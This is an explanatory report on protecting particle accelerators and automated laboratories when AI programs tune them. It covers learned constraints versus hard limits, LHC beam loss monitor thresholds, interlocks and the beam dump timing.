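# Hardware Interlocks and Learned Constraints When AI Tunes Dangerous Physical Experiments

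## Machine protection, learned control and the hazards they deal with

At TRIUMF, a particle accelerator laboratory in Vancouver, a program steers the beam by setting the currents in six magnets. After each change, it measures how much of the beam reaches a metal cup further down the line and uses the reading to choose the next six currents. *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program needed 27 rounds on average to get well over 90% of the beam through. Each current can range from −100 to +100 amperes, and some combinations steer the beam into the wall of its pipe. In a second set of trials, the program also controlled eight focusing magnets. With helium, an average of only 4.7% of the beam was reaching the cup at the end of those runs. The result at TRIUMF was only a failed tune, but losing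 that much of a more powerful beam could melt the pipe.

AI programs now tune accelerators, lasers and automated laboratories, and two kinds of limit keep them away from dangerous settings. A learned constraint is a limit that comes from data or training, and it is only as reliable as the model behind it. A hard limit is a fixed limit that something outside the AI enforces and that the AI cannot change or override.

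### Accelerators and tuning

A particle accelerator speeds up charged particles with electric fields and keeps them on course with magnets. Some magnets bend the beam, others focus it, and small correctors nudge it back to the middle of the pipe. Pumps keep the pipe at a very low pressure. Particles pass through a linear accelerator once, but they can circulate in a storage ring for many hours.

Tuning means adjusting the settings of all this equipment to get or keep the beam an experiment needs. Fermilab's *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) describes tuning as a daily job for control-room operators that mostly involves minor adjustments. *A Start To End Machine Learning Approach To Maximize Scientific Throughput* (2025) reports that operators at LCLS, an X-ray laser in California that runs on an electron accelerator, regularly adjust hundreds of variables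 and monitor thousands. They also have to reconfigure the machine for each set of experiments that needs a different beam.

The TRIUMF program uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the beam and uses it to pick each trial. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which an AI chooses its next action from what it observes. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, describes the usual set-up for accelerators. The policy receives beam measurements and responds with small changes to magnet currents or similar settings. During training, the learning algorithm uses a beam-quality score to select which responses to reinforce. An optimiser normally restarts its search for every new task, whereas a trained policy can respond at once.

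In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025), Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on a high-power proton accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. Their policy controlled the current in the main magnet coils, twelve smaller correction coils and one accelerating voltage. It needed a few hours of training on the real machine for each configuration, and then ran the accelerator overnight with low beam losses.

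### Why mistakes are expensive

For a beam that circulates in bunches, the stored energy is a simple product:

stored energy = number of bunches × protons per bunch × energy per proton

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre ring at CERN near Geneva, has a design value of 2,808 bunches with 1.15 × 10¹¹ protons in each, at 7 tera-electronvolts (TeV) per proton. A single proton at 7 TeV carries 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ joules, which is next to nothing. But there are a great many protons:

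2,808 × (1.15 × 10¹¹) × (1.12 × 10⁻⁶ J) ≈ 3.62 × 10⁸ J

That is 362 megajoules (MJ) in each of the two beams. Sakharov (2026) derives the same figure in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*. At 6.8 TeV, the energy of the LHC's third run, the same number of protons would hold about 352 MJ. The design figure is more than a hundred times that of any earlier accelerator, according to *Machine Protection, Interlocks and Availability* (2017), a chapter of the design report for the LHC's upgrade. The target for the upgrade is about 700 MJ.

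Total energy is a poor guide to danger because it doesn't show how fast the energy is released. Schmidt (2016) points out in *Machine Protection* that 362 MJ is the energy in 90 kg of TNT and also in 15 kg of chocolate. An accelerator beam can release its energy within tens of microseconds. One trip round the LHC takes 89 microseconds, and a beam that released all 362 MJ in that time would deliver about four terawatts. Sakharov stresses that this figure only illustrates scale, since a beam on its proper course keeps nearly all its energy.

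The volume that absorbs the energy matters just as much. One megajoule can heat and melt about 1.5 kg of copper, so the whole beam, spread evenly, could melt roughly half a tonne. But a real beam is very narrow, so its energy is concentrated. Schmidt estimates that a single 7 TeV proton deposits 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ joules per kilogram at the hottest point of its path, about 25 cm inside a copper block. Heating and melting copper takes 6.3 × 10⁵ joules per kilogram, so about 4 × 10¹⁰ protons are enough to melt the copper at that point if they all hit the same place. That is a third of one bunch, or about one part in 8,000 of the beam.

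Superconducting magnets are even more delicate. By Schmidt's figures, 5% of one bunch could damage their coils. They quench long before that point, suddenly losing their superconductivity and turning their stored energy into heat. About 10 millijoules per cubic centimetre is enough to cause a quench, according to *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016). A quench does not necessarily break anything, but it can stop operation for ten minutes to many hours.

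Linear accelerators hold little energy at any one moment, but they are hazardous because the source keeps supplying more. The European Spallation Source in Sweden has a design power of 5 megawatts on average and 125 megawatts within each pulse. Schmidt (2016) writes in *Introduction to Machine Protection* that a misdirected beam there deposits up to 130 kilojoules in a millisecond. In the early part of the accelerator, a beam of 2 mm radius starts to melt metal after about 200 microseconds, and Schmidt wants the beam off in roughly a tenth of that time. No operator can react within about 20 microseconds, and neither can a tuning program that takes seconds over each step, however good its decisions are.

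Even a small beam loss of a few hundred joules, about the energy of a pistol bullet, can do limited damage inside a sensitive accelerating cavity.

### Control, machine protection and personnel protection

The control system sets currents and voltages and reads instruments to produce the beam that people want. Schmidt lists a control system sending the wrong current to a magnet as one cause of accidental beam loss. An AI that tunes the machine works through the control system, so for machine protection it is another possible source of wrong settings.

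A machine protection system consists of the sensors, logic and actuators that prevent damage to equipment, and engineers keep it separate from the controls that run the machine. Its basic element is the interlock, which blocks or stops operation when a stated condition is not met. For instance, if a magnet's cooling fails, an interlock switches off the magnet's power supply. This automatic stop is called a trip, and it should leave the equipment in a safe state, one in which it can remain without causing harm. At TRIUMF, a trip puts a metal cup in front of the ion source to stop the beam. At the LHC, the beam is already circulating, so magnets steer it out of the ring into a large absorber, the only component that can survive the full beam.

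Sakharov finds the same split in ATLAS, a large particle detector at the LHC. One system prepares the detector to take data. Another, with its own redundant equipment, can force the detector into a safe state whatever the first is doing.

Personnel protection is a third job. Schmidt puts people first, the environment second and equipment third. The main way to protect people is to keep everyone out of the area while the beam is on. At the LHC, a dedicated access safety system ties entry to the state of the accelerator. Governing bodies usually regulate personnel protection, while equipment protection is largely left to the laboratory, which wants to guard its investment. The beams of medical accelerators are too weak to damage the machine, but too high a dose can harm the patient. Schmidt notes that the techniques for preventing this resemble those of machine protection.

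### Three places for a limit

A limit that keeps an AI out of a dangerous range of magnet currents can be implemented in the AI's policy, in software between the policy and the machine, or in independent hardware.

Engineers put the limit in the policy by training the AI to avoid the range, which is called a learned constraint. In one CERN experiment that Anzalone reviews, the training run started over whenever the AI's actions broke an operating bound, and the AI learned the bounds from these restarts. A learned constraint can work well in ordinary conditions, but nothing forces the policy to keep within it in situations that training did not cover, and a simulator never matches the real machine exactly. Anzalone found that every existing accelerator deployment handles safety with penalties, restarts or simple clipping of actions, and that none offers a formal guarantee. Penalties are a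 poor fit because a single violation may do irreversible damage.

Software between the policy and the machine can refuse or trim a command before the hardware receives it. TRIUMF's control system does this by restricting each device to a permitted range and capping how fast a setting may change. The tuning program cannot access the accelerating cavities, and an operator can stop it at any time. For AI agents built on language models, the equivalent is a command gate, which checks each command against fixed rules that are hard limits if the AI cannot rewrite them.

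A range check, however, tests each device's setting separately, and the danger often lies in the combination of settings. In the TRIUMF helium runs, the control system kept every current within its permitted range, but about 95% of the beam still went off course.

Independent hardware can respond to what the beam actually does. Beam loss monitors, for example, detect the radiation produced when beam particles strike the machine, and can trigger a trip when the reading crosses a threshold. Two of Schmidt's design rules bear directly on AI. Critical protection should not depend on complex software that runs under an operating system and needs the general computer network, and nobody should be able to change the most critical parameters remotely. A system built this way works the same whether a person or a neural network chose the bad setting.

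Human operators also choose bad settings. When operators at the Paul Scherrer Institute changed their machine's configuration by hand four times, they set off 13 interlocks, seven of them during the hardest change, which took 47 minutes. Before Haj Tahar and colleagues let the AI control the machine, they scanned it manually to find where the interlocks would act, and set the AI's range for the two most powerful controls well inside those points. They also trained the policy to use the correction coils sparingly, and ran the training at 20 microamperes, a hundredth of the 2 milliamperes that operators used to set up the machine. Their campaign therefore had limits in the trained policy, in the AI's control ranges and, outermost, in the hardware interlocks.

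Hardware limits can stop a healthy machine when a temperature sensor is faulty, which is called a false trip. Schmidt warns that an accelerator with too many interlocks may never switch on. Some failures also happen too fast for any sensor to catch, and the only defence against them is a solid block of material in the right place.

### How automated accelerators are

Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues (2026), in *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community*, adapted the well-known levels of driving automation to accelerators.

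| Level | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Operators set currents and voltages by hand |
| 1 | Operational assistance | Software converts physics quantities into hardware settings, monitors beam losses and provides software interlocks |
| 2 | Partial automation | Sequencers run repetitive tasks, and operators can start an optimiser that adjusts several settings |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Feedback keeps the machine steady, and operators act when goals or conditions change |
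| 4 | High-level automation | Software performs setup, recommissioning and fine-tuning under human supervision |
| 5 | Full automation | The machine starts, optimises, shuts down and recovers from faults without an operator, except where it needs physical repair |

They then surveyed participants in an accelerator operations workshop in September 2025 and received 29 complete responses. About a third put their machine at level 1. Only the LHC was rated at level 4, and nobody reported level 0 or level 5. Nearly 60% expect to reach level 3 or higher after upgrades already approved or planned. Almost 60% expect to reach level 4 in about ten years, while one in ten still expect no real automation by then. No laboratory considered level 5 realistic in that time.

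These ratings are self-assessments from a small group. When two people independently rated the same accelerator, their ratings differed by one level in four of six comparisons, so individual ratings are accurate to about half a level. The finding that no one was at level 5 is more reliable than the exact shares.

The respondents expected progress to come mainly from automatic tuning algorithms (named by 62%) and sequencers (45%). Few mentioned neural networks, and hardly any mentioned language models. The response on language models may now be the most outdated. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) already cites a language-model system at the Advanced Light Source in California that turns plain-language requests into control scripts.

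Le Houx distinguishes automation (carrying out fixed tasks) from autonomy (deciding which tasks to carry out). A robot that changes samples a hundred times a second in a fixed order is highly automated but has no autonomy. Le Houx considers full autonomy an unacceptable risk at large facilities shared by many research groups, because failures are costly and every group brings a different experiment. Liability is also a concern, because if an AI drives a motor past its safe range, responsibility extends to whoever certified the AI.

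### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory in which software chooses experiments, runs them and uses the results to choose the next. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, trace the groundwork to a 1960s Stanford program that predicted chemical structures from mass spectrometry data. A system reported in 1982 separated chemical mixtures and adjusted its own solvents. In 2020, a mobile robot performed 688 experiments in eight days to find better catalysts for making hydrogen. On Tobias and Wahab's five-level scale, a laboratory counts as self-driving at level 3, where it completes at least one cycle of the scientific method by itself and needs people only when something unusual happens.

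The same level number can mean different things on different scales. Tobias and Wahab place A-Lab, a system at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that plans and makes inorganic powders, at level 4, and they think nobody has reached level 5. Le Houx treats A-Lab as a demonstration of level 5.

Laboratory equipment poses more varied hazards than an accelerator, and no single number summarizes them the way stored energy does for a beam. Language models increasingly serve as the interface to this equipment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command is more serious than a false sentence because it can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a safety hazard.

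The choice of where to put a limit is the same, though. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an AI agent picked the measurements for a chemical screening experiment and correctly identified the best-performing oxidant. A researcher first had to approve the campaign and switch it on. Laboratory software then validated and logged every request from the agent, which could not reach the instrument directly or change the limits the researcher had approved.

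## How beam loss monitors decide when to stop the beam

The LHC has nearly 4,000 beam loss monitors. About 3,600 are ionisation chambers, and 97% of those can stop the beam, according to *Beam Loss Monitoring for LHC Machine Protection* (Holzer, Dehning and colleagues, 2011). The other 300 or so are less sensitive detectors that only record.

### From a lost proton to a lost permit

If a tuning program sets one corrector magnet slightly wrong and the beam drifts off centre, the first stray protons will probably hit the pipe where a bending magnet meets a focusing magnet. The pipe is narrower there, the beam is at its widest, and a nearby corrector can push it furthest from the middle. Each lost proton sets off a shower of secondary particles in the metal. The shower is easiest to detect outside the magnet, about a metre downstream. *Beam Loss Monitors at LHC* (Dehning, 2016) explains that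 CERN simulated particle paths to find where protons were likely to hit, then simulated the damaging showers to decide where to put the monitors.

The ionisation chamber at that point is a cylinder with a sensitive volume of 1.5 litres. Shower particles knock electrons off the gas inside, and a high voltage pulls the charges to electrodes, which produces a current. Dehning (2014), in *Beam Loss Measurements at the LHC*, gives the output as 54 microcoulombs per gray (one gray is one joule of absorbed radiation per kilogram). The electrons arrive within about 150 nanoseconds. The ions are slower, but about 80% of the signal arrives within one 89-microsecond turn of the beam.

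Electronics in the tunnel convert the current into pulses, with more pulses for a stronger current, and count the pulses in each 40-microsecond interval. An optical fibre carries each count to the surface, where a chip keeps 12 running sums, each adding up the most recent counts over a different time window. The windows range from a single count to about two million counts, which span about 83 seconds. The chip compares each sum with its own threshold. If even one sum from one monitor exceeds its threshold, the chip removes the beam permit, a signal that must be continuously present for the beam to keep circulating, and this triggers the beam dump.

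In tests with beam, Holzer and colleagues measured 100 to 130 microseconds between when the injection magnet fired and when the permit was lost. The whole protection system, including the dump, is designed to respond in 270 microseconds, or three turns of the beam (Auchmann, Baer and colleagues, 2015, *Testing Beam-Induced Quench Levels of LHC Superconducting Magnets in Run 1*).

The electronics must measure a wide range of currents. The largest come from losses lasting one turn at injection energy, when magnets can tolerate the most. The smallest come from small, steady losses at full energy, which operators want to see well before they become dangerous. Dehning puts the required range at more than seven orders of magnitude, and experience with injection losses later added two more at the top. Even so, Holzer and colleagues found that losses above 23 gray per second saturated the electronics.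 At 54 microcoulombs per gray, that is a current of about 1.2 milliamperes.

### Why each monitor has 384 thresholds

At 7 TeV, an LHC magnet quenches when a loss deposits about 1 millijoule per cubic centimetre in its coil, and damage starts at about 1 joule per cubic centimetre. Holzer and colleagues give these figures, as does Sakharov, who warns that they are only representative scales. The actual levels depend on the magnet, the beam energy, the shape of the shower and how long the loss lasts, so the 10 millijoules quoted earlier for a quench can also be right. Because the damage level is roughly a thousand times higher than the quench level, a system that stops the beam before a magnet quenches also protects the magnet from damage, as Schmidt notes.

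Duration matters because the magnet's cooling needs time to work. Auchmann and colleagues distinguish three ranges:

- Below about 50 microseconds, the heat has no time to leave the cable. Only the cable's own heat capacity counts, and the limit is a fixed amount of energy.
- Between 50 microseconds and 5 seconds, liquid helium in the gaps between the strands absorbs much of the heat, so the cable can take more energy.
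- Beyond 5 seconds, heat leaves through the insulation as fast as it arrives, up to a point. The limit is then a rate, in milliwatts per cubic centimetre.

Measured as a rate, a magnet can tolerate a short loss about 10,000 times as intense as a steady one.

The thresholds have to fall as the beam accelerates, because the tolerable number of lost protons drops by about two orders of magnitude between injection at 450 giga-electronvolts (GeV) and 7 TeV. Each proton in a higher-energy beam deposits more energy when it hits, and the magnets carry more current to bend the beam, which leaves them closer to the point where superconductivity fails. The surface electronics receive the beam energy over a dedicated link and use it to pick one of 32 sets of thresholds.

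A worked example shows why one time window would not be enough. In *LHC Machine Protection*, Dehning gives early design estimates of 0.87 millijoules per cubic centimetre for losses lasting up to 10 milliseconds and 5.3 milliwatts per cubic centimetre for steady losses. Over 83 seconds, the steady limit allows 5.3 × 83 ≈ 440 millijoules per cubic centimetre. The example uses two of the twelve sums and assumes, for simplicity, that they measure energy in the coil directly and that the thresholds sit exactly at the quench level.

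| Loss | Total in the 10-millisecond sum (threshold 0.87 mJ/cm³) | Total in the 83-second sum (threshold 440 mJ/cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Short and intense: 1 mJ/cm³ within a millisecond | 1 mJ/cm³, trip | 1 mJ/cm³, no trip |
| Long and weak: 6 mW/cm³ for 83 seconds | 0.06 mJ/cm³, no trip | 498 mJ/cm³, trip |

The short loss reaches only 0.2% of the long sum's limit, and the weak loss never exceeds 7% of the short sum's limit. The weak loss deposits about 500 times as much energy as the short one before the window ends, yet it only just exceeds the long sum's limit, because the helium removes heat throughout. The ten other sums cover the durations in between, and one of them might detect the weak loss sooner.

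Both fast and slower losses occurred in the LHC's 2023 run with lead ions. Slides from CERN (2024) attribute eight beam dumps to fast losses at collimators, the movable blocks that intercept stray particles. In the examples listed, losses exceeded the dump limits when summed over 10 milliseconds, 0.655 seconds and 1.3 seconds. Slower losses near the end of acceleration repeatedly reached warning levels when summed over longer periods, up to 82 seconds.

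Each monitor has 384 thresholds, one for each combination of 12 sums and 32 energies, which gives about 1.5 million for the whole machine. The full configuration has nearly 4.5 million adjustable parameters, according to *Fault detection methods for the LHC BLM system at CERN* (Zamantzas, 2019).

### Where the thresholds come from

The monitor is outside the magnet and the danger is inside it, so engineers need a way to convert one into the other. For each kind of loss, they calculate:

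threshold = quench level × (monitor signal per lost proton ÷ energy density in the coil per lost proton)

Both quantities in the brackets come from shower simulations, and the quench level comes from a thermal model of the cable. However, Auchmann and colleagues found that a concentrated loss and a more spread-out one can produce nearly identical monitor readings, even though the concentrated loss heats the coil more at its hottest point.

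CERN checked the models by deliberately quenching magnets. In a 2008 test, operators quenched a bending magnet by steering 2 × 10⁹ protons into it at injection energy. The simulation matched the downstream monitor readings to within 20% and estimated a peak energy density of 36 millijoules per cubic centimetre in the coil. The thermal model predicted a quench at 38 millijoules per cubic centimetre, or about 2.1 × 10⁹ protons. Auchmann and colleagues caution against expecting such close agreement in general. In another short-loss test, the nearby monitors saturated, and the simulation and the thermal model disagreed by about 50%.

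Quench levels were harder to predict for losses lasting milliseconds. In one test at 4 TeV, a bunch of 4 × 10⁸ protons hit a focusing magnet without quenching it. In simulation, the bunch deposited at least 198 millijoules per cubic centimetre at the hottest point, but the thermal model had predicted a quench at 61 to 71. A second bunch, twice as large, quenched the magnet at an estimated 265 millijoules per cubic centimetre. Auchmann and colleagues therefore raised their estimate of the quench level for losses of this duration by a factor of four, and applied the same factor at 7 TeV.

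Auchmann and colleagues acknowledge that the test behind that correction may be a poor guide to dust, the main concern in this range. Dust falling into the beam causes a smooth burst of losses, but the test produced spikes about 300 microseconds apart, and the helium may have cooled the cable between them. If the spikes explain the result, a magnet could quench before its monitor trips. But a factor of four is small compared with the factor of a thousand between quench and damage, so an error would probably cause hours of lost operation rather than ruin a magnet. For steady losses, two tests gave opposite results, and CERN based its thresholds on the more cautious one.

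Operating experience led to further corrections, both up and down. After two quenches in 2008, CERN raised the thresholds by about 50%. A later test with circulating beam showed that some thresholds were two to three times too high, while dust events and a test with a thin carbon wire showed that certain magnets could tolerate more beam loss than expected. Holzer and colleagues report that CERN used these results to revise the thresholds for superconducting magnets before the 2011 run.

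### Who may change a threshold

CERN groups monitors in similar positions into families that share a table of master thresholds. Each monitor then has its own monitor factor, and Nemcic and Nebot Del Busto, in *Calculation of abort thresholds for the Beam Loss Monitoring System*, give the rule that combines them:

applied threshold = monitor factor × master threshold

The factor lies between 0 and 1, and the settings database enforces the upper limit. A monitor with a factor of 0.4, for example, trips at 40% of its master threshold. CERN used that value for some collimator monitors in the 2023 ion run because of remaining uncertainty about how much power the collimators could take. Anyone who can edit the factor could raise such a monitor's trip level to at most 2.5 times its original value. According to Holzer (2010), only a few people with an expert role may edit it.

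Master thresholds take more effort to change. In August 2015, Kalliokoski, Auchmann and colleagues presented a numbered change request to CERN's machine protection panel (*Changes to BLM thresholds during TS2*). It corrected the thresholds for two of the longer sums on 41 monitors near collimators and left every monitor factor unchanged. The software for editing settings compares new values with old ones and checks the size of each change. Dehning adds that two independent people must sign electronically at the last step. These precautions mainly guard against human error, which a workshop summary from CERN (2014) lists as a concern in a system with 1.5 million threshold values.

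Like a learned constraint, a threshold is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the simulations and tests used to set it. It is still a hard limit for a tuning program, provided the program cannot write to the settings database.

### Self-tests and fail-safe design

A monitor that has stopped working shows no loss, just as a working monitor does when there is no loss to detect. CERN deals with this partly through fail-safe design, in which a fault in the protection system should itself stop the beam. The electronics must generate a signal at a set frequency to keep the beam permit, and a dump request, a reset or a failure changes that frequency. A card that loses power therefore has the same effect as a card that detects a dangerous loss.

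Duplication also helps. The tunnel electronics process the digital signal in three parallel copies, take a vote, and send the result over two optical links with error-checking codes. The surface electronics detect a disconnected link within 25 nanoseconds. Nobody has found a way to duplicate the first, analogue part of the chain, because splitting the chamber's current would spoil its range of nine orders of magnitude. Dehning's 2008 analysis found that the chambers and their cables contributed most to the risk of missing a dangerous loss, even though similar chambers at an older CERN accelerator had run for 30 years without damage.

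Regular tests look for the remaining faults. Every 24 hours, a counter in the surface electronics demands a new round:

- The electronics vary the high voltage on each chamber, which induces a small current, and check that the expected signal comes out at the other end. This covers everything except the ionisation of the gas.
- Each card in turn receives an order to remove the permit, and the controller checks that it does.
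- Software compares the thresholds and serial numbers stored in the chips with the reference database.

If a test fails or nobody runs it in time, the system withholds the permit. An overdue test prevents the next beam from starting but does not interrupt one that is already circulating. To check the ionisation itself, technicians hold a radioactive source next to each chamber at intervals of a year or more. These long intervals are acceptable because a chamber that has leaked and filled with air still gives a usable signal.

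Before installing new firmware, engineers also check that every threshold can trigger a dump. One crate of electronics holds 16 cards with 16 detectors each, so with 12 sums and 32 energies the full test has 16 × 16 × 12 × 32 = 98,304 cases.

These measures still left one gap, which appeared during early operation when someone cut a power cable at the surface. The internal monitoring detected the fault, but its warning did not affect the permit, so nothing would have stopped the beam until the next regular test. Sakharov calls this kind of fault a latent loss of protection, because the machine still has permission to run although part of its protection has gone. CERN added the missing link in software immediately and in hardware later.

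### The cost of false trips

Every extra check is another possible cause of a false trip, which can stop the beam for hours. In 2011, the LHC's fastest return to stable beams after a dump took 2.4 hours. Recovery from a quench takes longer because the magnet needs another six to ten hours to cool down again. Beam time is therefore wasted if the threshold is low enough to trip on harmless losses or high enough to allow quenches.

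The design allowed the monitors fewer than 20 false dumps a year, and a reliability model predicted 10 to 17. Holzer and colleagues counted three in 2010, which they scale to between 7 and 14 for a standard year of operation, close to the model's prediction.

Electrical noise could also trigger a beam dump. It is worst in the 40-microsecond sum, which has no averaging to smooth it out, and in monitors connected by cables up to 800 metres long. CERN aimed to keep noise to no more than a tenth of every threshold, which is harder at higher beam energies because the thresholds are lower. Better-shielded cables cut the noise by more than a factor of five, and noise caused no dumps up to mid-2011.

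Another approach is to stop the beam only when several monitors detect high losses. At HERA, a German accelerator with superconducting magnets, the system dumped the beam after four monitors had reached their thresholds, according to *Beam Loss Monitors* (2020). This prevented a single faulty monitor from stopping the machine. But a very localised loss might reach only one or two monitors, so a laboratory that uses this rule may need several times as many detectors at critical places. The LHC instead lets any one connected monitor stop the beam, although this causes more false trips.

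### What the monitors miss

According to Dehning, losses that last less than four turns, or 356 microseconds, are too fast for the monitors to stop the beam in time, so only collimators and absorbers can protect the equipment. If the injection magnets misfire, for instance, the beam can hit something on its first pass. The monitors record the event, but the record is useful only for diagnosing the fault afterwards.

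A loss can also happen far from any monitor, because dust can fall into the beam anywhere along tens of kilometres of magnets, not just at the narrow points that the original simulations identified. Sakharov reports that some magnets quenched after only about 6 × 10⁷ collisions between protons and dust, roughly one proton in five million. During the shutdown that began in 2013, CERN moved a third of the monitors on the focusing-magnet sections of the LHC's arcs to places where they could detect dust losses better. But large losses rarely show up in just one place. Holzer and colleagues found that more than six nearby monitors, as well as monitors at the collimators, registered each dust event that caused a dump.

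The opposite problem occurs near the injection points, where showers from upstream can trip monitors even though the magnets beside them are in no danger. The 2014 workshop summary from CERN describes a plan to group the most affected monitors so that operators could blind them during injection, and to add less sensitive detectors that cannot trigger a dump. This would prevent false trips but deliberately leave a gap in protection.

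Other dangers involve no beam loss. The LHC's magnets store about 10 gigajoules, nearly 28 times the energy of one full beam, and an electrical fault can release part of it even when there is no beam in the machine. Leaking helium can displace the oxygen in the tunnel. Detecting these hazards takes voltage, pressure and oxygen sensors. Even when a fault ends in beam loss, another sensor may detect it sooner. Some magnet circuits have fast current monitors that trigger a beam dump when the current starts to change, before the beam has moved far enough to hit anything, with the beam loss monitors as a backup. A tuning program can also bring the beam very close to the wall without any beam loss monitor responding, so low readings don't prove that a setting has much margin left.

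## How interlocks combine permits, exceptions and the beam dump

Beam loss monitors are one of about 180 systems that can stop the LHC's beams. Magnet power supplies, vacuum valves, collimators and particle detectors also have their own sensors, spread around 27 kilometres of tunnel. The beam interlock system connects all of these to the equipment that removes the beams, which is in one place. *A Beam Interlock System for CERN High Energy Accelerators* (Todd, 2006) describes a design in which beam may circulate only while every connected system gives permission.

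### From local permits to a signal round the ring

Each connected system sends a permit, an electrical signal meaning that it is ready for beam, to a nearby controller. Each beam has sixteen controllers, two at each of eight points around the ring, and each controller accepts up to 14 permits. It combines them with a logical AND:

local permit = permit 1 AND permit 2 AND … AND permit 14

One missing permit cancels the local permit, whatever the state of the other inputs. The system that withdrew its permit, not the controller, diagnoses the fault.

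The local permit operates a switch in a loop of optical fibre. A generator near the beam dump sends a 10-megahertz signal, the beam permit, through all sixteen switches and back to the dump. If any switch opens, the signal disappears, which triggers the dump. A cut fibre or a controller without power has the same effect. An oscillating signal is safer than a steady voltage because most faults leave a line stuck on or off, and neither state resembles a 10-megahertz signal.

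Each beam has two loops that carry signals in opposite directions, so the loss of signal from a break always reaches the dump by the shorter route. Todd (2005), in *The Architecture, Design and Realisation of the LHC Beam Interlock System*, specifies that losing the signal on either loop is enough to dump the beam.

The detector at the dump counts the rising and falling edges of the signal over 5 microseconds. It should count 100, but it accepts 95 to 105. Todd calculated that random transmission errors occur about every five seconds on each loop, so the beam would rarely last a minute without this tolerance. With it, the errors should end about one LHC run early every six years.

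As a second, riskier precaution against false trips, each controller ignores any interruption of a permit that lasts less than 1.6 microseconds. But every new interruption restarts the timer, so a rapid series of them could hide a genuine request to stop for as long as the series continued. Todd calls this potentially dangerous. The remedy is to count the interruptions and alert the operators. This is weaker than an interlock because, as Sakharov explains, an alarm informs people but doesn't change what the machine can do next.

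The logic runs on programmable chips configured as simple circuits, with no software in the critical path. Todd wanted the system to respond predictably to any given situation, which ruled out ordinary software as well as neural networks and other learning machines. Todd cites a British study of highly safety-critical programs in which up to 10% of the modules or functions deviated from their specification in at least one mode of operation. Even a simple circuit can contain a design mistake, so each controller has two copies of the logic, and CERN planned to have different engineers design them for slightly different chips.

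### The dump and its time budget

When the permit disappears, 15 fast magnets called kickers deflect the beam out of its orbit, and 15 more magnets bend it into a separate line. Ten more kickers then sweep it across the face of a graphite block several hundred metres away. The sweep spreads the same total energy over a larger area of the block. Without it, the whole beam would strike almost the same spot.

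The first kickers take about 3 microseconds to reach full strength. Protons passing during that time would be only partly deflected and could hit the machine. Operators therefore leave a 3-microsecond gap in the beam, called the abort gap, and the kickers fire only when it arrives. If the gap has just passed, the dump has to wait a full turn.

The kick must also match the beam's energy, because the same kick deflects a 7 TeV proton much less than a 450 GeV one. An energy-tracking system continuously compares the kickers' charging voltages with the beam energy. If the voltages begin to deviate from what that energy requires, the system requests a dump while the kickers can still perform it properly.

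These steps give the following budget for a loss that a beam loss monitor detects. The first figure is Sakharov's, and the others follow from Todd's worst case.

| Step | Time (µs) | Running total (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss monitor detects the loss and withdraws its permit | 80 | 80 |
| Interlock system carries the request to the dump | 100 | 180 |
| Kickers wait for the gap | 89 | 269 |
| Last proton leaves the ring, one turn later | 89 | 358 |

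Most of the 100 microseconds in the second row is travel time. The interface to the connected system takes up to 7 microseconds, the longest cable 6.5, the controller 2 and the detector at the dump 5. The remaining 79.5 microseconds allow for light to cross half the ring in optical fibre, with some margin. Light travels more slowly in glass than in a vacuum, so the signal takes almost as long to cover half the ring as the protons take to circle it.

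The total is about four turns, which agrees with Dehning's limit for the shortest loss that the monitors can stop in time. The last three rows make up the three turns that CERN usually quotes as the response time. In the best case, when the loss is close to the dump and the gap is just arriving, the fibre delay and the wait disappear and the total falls to about 190 microseconds.

Whether this is fast enough depends on the failure. Sakharov compares the two times as a ratio:

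timing ratio = response time ÷ time available before the damage

The ratio must be below one, with some margin for error. A failure that takes a millisecond to become dangerous has a ratio of 0.36. Sakharov treats a millisecond, or roughly ten turns, as the practical minimum for active protection to work. A failure that takes three turns has a ratio of 1.3, so the beam would cause damage before the dump finished.

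Some magnet faults fall in between. One of the worst that Todd lists affects the magnets that separate the two beams near a collision point, and can make a beam unstable within several turns. For faults like this, CERN relies on its fast current monitors. Sakharov gives their response time as about 20 microseconds, only 60 microseconds shorter than a loss monitor's, so their main advantage is that they can start responding several turns earlier.

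### Which layer stops which failure

*Protection of the LHC* (Schmidt, 2005) shows how several layers protect the injection of new beam. Software first checks that every element is in the right state. A procedure then requires operators to start with a weak beam. Hardware monitors can still block the injection if, say, a power supply trips at the last moment. If all these layers fail, an absorber already in place intercepts the beam.

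| Layer | Response time | Failures it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbers and collimators | None, because they are already in position | Kicker misfires and other errors within about three turns |
| Hardware interlocks | About 20 µs to 100 ms to detect a fault, plus the dump | Magnet faults, quenches, rising beam losses, vacuum faults, equipment out of position |
| Software interlocks | Slower, because they first gather data from other systems | Unsafe combinations that no single device can detect |
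| Operating procedures | Applied before each planned step; an operator needs 1 to 10 seconds to request a dump | Foreseeable mistakes in injection, acceleration and other planned changes |

The fastest failures involve the kickers, because they are built to move the beam a long way within one turn. The injection kickers reach full strength in less than a microsecond, so a misfire is too fast for the loss monitors.

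CERN's defence is an absorber nearly 6 metres long, and its position follows from how the beam moves. Focusing magnets make a deflected beam swing from side to side around its proper course. For a kick error θ, the displacement at a point further along is:

displacement = √(β₁β₂) × sin(Δμ) × θ

Here β₁ and β₂ describe the focusing strength at the kicker and at the absorber, and Δμ is how far the swing has progressed between them. The sine is largest at 90 degrees, so the absorber should be placed a quarter of a swing after the kicker, where a wrongly kicked beam is furthest off course.

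The machine needs similar protection from the dump kickers, which spray a series of bunches across it if they fire outside the gap. A carbon absorber about 9 metres long shields the superconducting magnets downstream.

A machine with absorbers still needs the other layers of protection. Some absorbers move, and one set too far from the beam protects nothing, so hardware interlocks check their positions before injection. Ordinary collimators also cannot survive the full beam, so the interlocks have to dump most of it.

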